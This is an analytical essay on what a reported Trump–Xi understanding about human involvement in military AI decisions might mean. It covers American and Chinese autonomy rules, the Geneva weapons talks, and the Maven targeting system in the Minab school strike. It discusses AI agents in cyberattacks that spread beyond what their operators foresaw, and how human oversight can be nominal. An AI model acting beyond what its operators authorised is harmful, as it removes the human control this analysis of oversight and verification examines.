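Under A, a human takes part in every military decision that AI makes, even one drone's choice between two trucks. B forbids AI to act autonomously at any point during a major action. C requires a human only at the launch of a major operation. A president could order an air campaign on Monday, let software choose and strike every target until Friday, and still comply with C.

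### "Involved" and "major"

An officer can be involved in an attack by approving each strike, which puts a human in the loop, by supervising a system that attacks by itself, with the power to stop it, or by ordering the operation and leaving the rest to machines. If the system picks a bad target, an officer who approves each strike can refuse it, and a supervisor can stop the attack if they notice the mistake in time. An officer who only gave the order may not learn about the mistake until the next day.

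"Major" could refer to the size of the force, the number of people likely to die or the risk of a wider war, and an attack can be major by one measure and minor by another. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad airport. The attack took only a few missiles, so by size it was minor. But Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases that housed American troops, which makes the attack look major in hindsight. An officer has to decide whether a rule applies before knowing how the other side will respond.

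### Four cases

| Case | A: a human in every decision AI makes | B: no autonomy in major actions | C: a human in every major launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software proposes hundreds of targets, and officers approve each within seconds | Kept, because an officer approves each target | Kept, because the software attacks nothing itself | Kept if a commander ordered the campaign |
| A commander launches drones that then choose their own targets | Kept only if ordering or supervising counts as involvement | Broken if the raid is major | Kept, because the commander launched the drones |
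| A ship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles | Kept only if supervising, or switching the system on, counts | Probably does not apply, because shooting down a missile is rarely a major action | Does not apply, because the ship launches no operation |
| An AI agent runs a cyberattack | Kept only if ordering or supervising counts | Broken if the attack is major | Kept if a person ordered it, broken if the agent starts a major attack itself |

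All three wordings allow the targeting software, although an officer who spends a few seconds on a target can hardly check it. Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024 that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target that a system called Lavender had marked. The Israeli army disputed his account and described the system as a database that analysts consult. If Abraham was right, a person was involved in each decision but contributed very little to it.

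B and C would have different effects on the use of drones. A commander who sends 500 drones across a strait has clearly launched the operation, which is all C requires. B would forbid the drones from picking their own targets once they arrived. A military would least like to comply with B in this case, because an enemy can jam the radio link a drone needs to get a person's permission.

Missile defence is a problem for A. A missile that skims the sea at three times the speed of sound comes over the horizon about 25 kilometres from a ship and arrives roughly 25 seconds later. The American and Chinese navies both have guns that find, track and fire at such missiles by themselves. If A required an officer to approve each burst of fire, both navies would have to weaken their defences, and it seems unlikely that either president would agree to that in a short conversation. Either "involved" includes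 the officer who switches the gun on, or A is broader than what the presidents meant.

Cyberattacks are the hardest to judge, because an AI agent makes many small decisions about which machines to enter and what to do there, and the person who ordered the attack may not foresee where it will go. Even malware without AI can spread further than its creators planned. In 2017 the Russian program NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, spread to shipping and drug companies around the world and did damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. A person launched it, so it would not have violated C.

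### The American rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The last public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It chiefly requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that such judgment requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. If Bessent meant the same thing by "involved", the United States already complies with A.

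An official who briefed reporters on the 2023 version of the directive said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Instead, it requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before the Department of Defense develops it and again before the department deploys it, unless the weapon is exempt, as the department explained when it announced the update. One exemption covers supervised systems, such as a ship's guns, that defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden attack.

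The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities, so the AI agent in the table falls under other, mostly classified, rules. Targeting software is also outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, as long as officers choose the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this exclusion is a mistake and proposes treating the software that runs the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon would then have to test and review the program that suggests targets much as it does the missile.

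Of the three wordings, only B is clearly stricter than the directive. Under the directive, a commander may use autonomous drones in a major battle if they have passed their reviews and he uses them lawfully, but B would forbid this. If Trump gave Xi a promise like B and meant it literally, the Pentagon would have to rewrite the directive.

The Pentagon was supposed to have rewritten the directive by November anyway. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text.

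Trump's order contains some language about control. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the updated directive ensures that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and it asks for AI that is reliable, "steerable, and controllable". In the same summary, commanders at every level are personally accountable for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, a scope that the law firm Crowell & Moring also reports. That passage does not make a commander answerable for what an autonomous weapon destroys.

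A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He asked what the Pentagon would do if a new text sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He credited the 2023 version with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, can be stopped and resist tampering, all of which a supervisor needs. If the new directive dropped these conditions, an officer could still be "involved" in Bessent's sense but have much less power to prevent a mistake.

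Other signs point towards more autonomy. According to Sputnik, which relayed Western reports on an internal document, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in 2026, and the new text considers moving from actions that humans initiate to actions that AI initiates under human control. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars, or an enemy's success with AI, might force the United States to use fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the changes came from years of study.

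An AI that initiates an attack under a person's supervision would probably satisfy A and C, since the supervisor is involved, but it would be hard to reconcile with B. Bessent's three wordings therefore have different implications for the next decision American planners expect to make.

Hegseth announced a plan on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star officer for the military's scattered drone programmes. Under a memo of 30 November, eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Vincent reports deadlines for new career fields, talks with Congress and nominating a commander, but no instruction that follows from the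 understanding. A one-page memo about setting up a headquarters need not mention one. But if Trump had promised Xi to keep AI from acting autonomously in major operations, this command would be among the first that needed to know.

Supervision also needs staff. The Pentagon office charged since 2022 with overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

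The American position on nuclear weapons is much firmer. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision. The provision carries no penalty, and a bill to ban autonomous nuclear launches, which Senator Edward Markey and others introduced in 2023, did not become law. Still, only the president can order a nuclear attack, so the understanding would not change American practice here. The United States and China had already affirmed the same principle in the Lima statement.

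### The Chinese rules

China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09 for its own forces. It has set out its public position in papers to the United Nations, mainly one from July 2022 that divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" types.

The paper gives an unacceptable weapon five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- It works without human intervention or control throughout its task.
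- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

An acceptable weapon may have a high degree of autonomy but is "always under human control". In the paper, this means that people can use the weapon reliably and suspend it at any time, and that it complies with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

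A weapon seems to count as "unacceptable" only if it has all five characteristics. Such a weapon would be useless to any army because it would attack everything, including the army's own troops, and could not be switched off. A swarm of drones that chooses its own targets would escape the label if it had an off switch or could tell a tank from a bus. An earlier Chinese paper listed nearly the same five characteristics in 2018, and Chinese delegates backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Later that year, Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, described Beijing's approach to these weapons as "strategic ambiguity".

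In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI that "always remains under human control", almost the same words his diplomats used for acceptable weapons in the 2022 paper. In their usage, a weapon can be under human control even if it finds and attacks targets by itself, as long as someone can stop it. An American who heard Xi might well think that China wanted a person involved in every decision, but China had promised much less than that in 2022.

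Under the paper, China could use every system in the table. Officers choose the targets in the first case, a ship's guns have an off switch, and a cyberattack that kills nobody lacks the first characteristic of an unacceptable weapon. B would forbid autonomy that the paper allows, so it would require a real change from China too. C would not, because China's armed forces take their orders from the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi heads. The party has every reason to want major operations to begin only on its orders.

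China says less than the United States about how it keeps AI out of nuclear command. Its clearest public commitment is Xi's affirmation in Lima, and it has published no law or doctrine that describes who must confirm a launch order or what software may do before then. Its policy of never using nuclear weapons first makes a hurried launch less likely, but China has been building early-warning systems that could let it fire back before enemy warheads land. Its leaders would then have only minutes to decide, and a commander would be most tempted to rely on a computer's judgment during that time.

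### Positions at the United Nations

While Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were also arguing about military AI. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, and the parties had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons.

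In a working paper on 4 November, the United States had proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding text, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. It argued that the laws of war already apply to these weapons and that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians.

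Most governments wanted more. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. On Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still required them to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone.

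The experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward", according to JURIST. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Campaigners add "meaningful" so that having a person approve whatever the screen shows would not count as human control.

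Bessent spoke on CNBC on the last scheduled day of this conference. His account doesn't contradict the American position there. Washington was asking for flexibility, and an unwritten understanding between two presidents is about as flexible as a rule can be. But a literal promise of B would contradict the working paper, since the United States was defending autonomous functions as good for civilians that same month.

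China's part in the outcome is less clear. JURIST, Edwards and Løvold all blame the United States and Russia, and none names China as an obstacle. China has supported binding rules in principle, but only for the extreme weapons covered by its own definition. When the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, the United States voted in favour and China abstained.

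Neither government has been keen on statements about human control drafted by other countries. In 2026 both declined to endorse a declaration at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, which 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to BTW Media. The non-binding declaration called for human control over AI, clear military command and careful assessment of risks. A government that refuses such a text might still accept a similar point in private with its main rival, because it worries most about that rival's behaviour. Even so, the refusals make it less likely that Trump and Xi meant anything as sweeping as A.

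There is much wider agreement on nuclear weapons than on conventional ones. At UN talks on military AI in Geneva in 2026, many participants stressed that people must make decisions about nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. They couldn't agree on conventional weapons, where proposals ranged from a legal ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people.

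### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a test of how much human involvement achieves. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find targets. Sputnik, citing earlier press reports, wrote that Maven ran on Anthropic's AI model Claude and that the military used it to choose targets when planning operations against Iran.

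With Maven's help, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blame old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams work at once and planners prepare some targets months ahead. If 20 teams had shared the work equally and started from nothing, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. In that time a team could look at a recent photograph, but probably couldn't question the information in the target's file.

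Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Palantir denies responsibility and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

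Palantir has an interest in saying so, but its denial is compatible with the officials' account. If a database still listed the school as a military building, the software could have worked as designed and still passed on the error, and the officers could have trusted it too much. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell how much of the blame belongs to the old data, the software or the officers.

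Outdated data can lead to deadly strikes even when people make every decision without AI. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency. Many in China still don't believe it was an accident.

If a human approved the strike on Minab, the United States complied with all three of Bessent's wordings. Trump ordered the war, officers approved the targets, and no machine attacked by itself. The understanding would have required nothing that might have saved the children. A rule aimed at that kind of mistake would have to cover what the officer knows and how much time the officer has to check it, for example by requiring a recent image of every building before an attack. Trump and Xi could agree on such a rule, but nothing Bessent said suggests they discussed one.

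Human involvement still has value. A person who approves targets can at least notice that a building has a playground, and investigators can later ask that person what he saw. B and C are also aimed at a different danger, a machine starting or widening a war when no one meant to, and Minab doesn't show whether they would prevent that.

### Undefined terms and secret software

Noah Tan argues in the law journal Just Security that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning even inside Washington, where people routinely confuse weapons that a person supervises with weapons that need no person. The Congressional Research Service says governments have not agreed on an international definition either. Trump and Xi could therefore each sincerely promise to avoid autonomy in major actions without changing which drones their armies buy.

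Even with good definitions, neither side could easily check the other. Inspectors can count missiles from satellite photographs, but a drone that waits for approval may look the same as one that doesn't. The difference can be a line of code that an army can change after the inspectors leave. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggested that governments might limit things outsiders can see, such as a weapon's physical features or behavior, or else accept much more intrusive inspections.

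The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed another method in 2013. Each weapon would keep a sealed record of every attack, including the data the operator saw and the order he gave. The army would give inspectors only a short code computed from the record. The code would reveal nothing secret, but an altered record would no longer match it. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could demand the record itself and check it against the code.

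The method could show that an operator ordered a particular attack, but not that he thought about it. It would fail if an army built some weapons without the recorder. It would also require the United States and China to let foreigners examine some of their most secret equipment, which neither has offered to do.

Without checks, each country has to worry that it will lose a battle by holding back when the other doesn't, even though both would be safer if both held back. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans called this a "prisoner's dilemma" at the A Coruña summit, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The fear is strongest for the drones in the table, where waiting for a person takes time, and much weaker for the launch of a war, which leaders want to decide themselves. C is therefore the wording that both governments are most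 likely to honour without inspectors, but also the one that would change military practice least.

Defenders of modest understandings accept much of this. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now, according to the South China Morning Post. But he thought countries broadly agreed that the laws of war apply to AI weapons and that humans must keep control over the use of force. On his view, the two strongest military powers would reinforce a principle that others already hold. Sullivan's defence of the Lima statement, that one has to start somewhere, would also apply here.

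Campaigners have heard this argument before and distrust it. According to Løvold, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, called the Geneva result "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. His complaint would also apply to the Trump–Xi understanding if the two governments used it to avoid writing anything down.

Even C could be useful in a crisis. Suppose an unmanned Chinese boat sank an American ship and Beijing blamed a software malfunction. If both governments had publicly accepted C, Washington could ask who had authorised the boat's mission and what orders it had. Beijing would have to name someone or admit that nobody was involved, and either answer would help the Americans judge whether the sinking was an accident or the start of a war. This would work only if Chinese officers knew that their president had accepted the rule.
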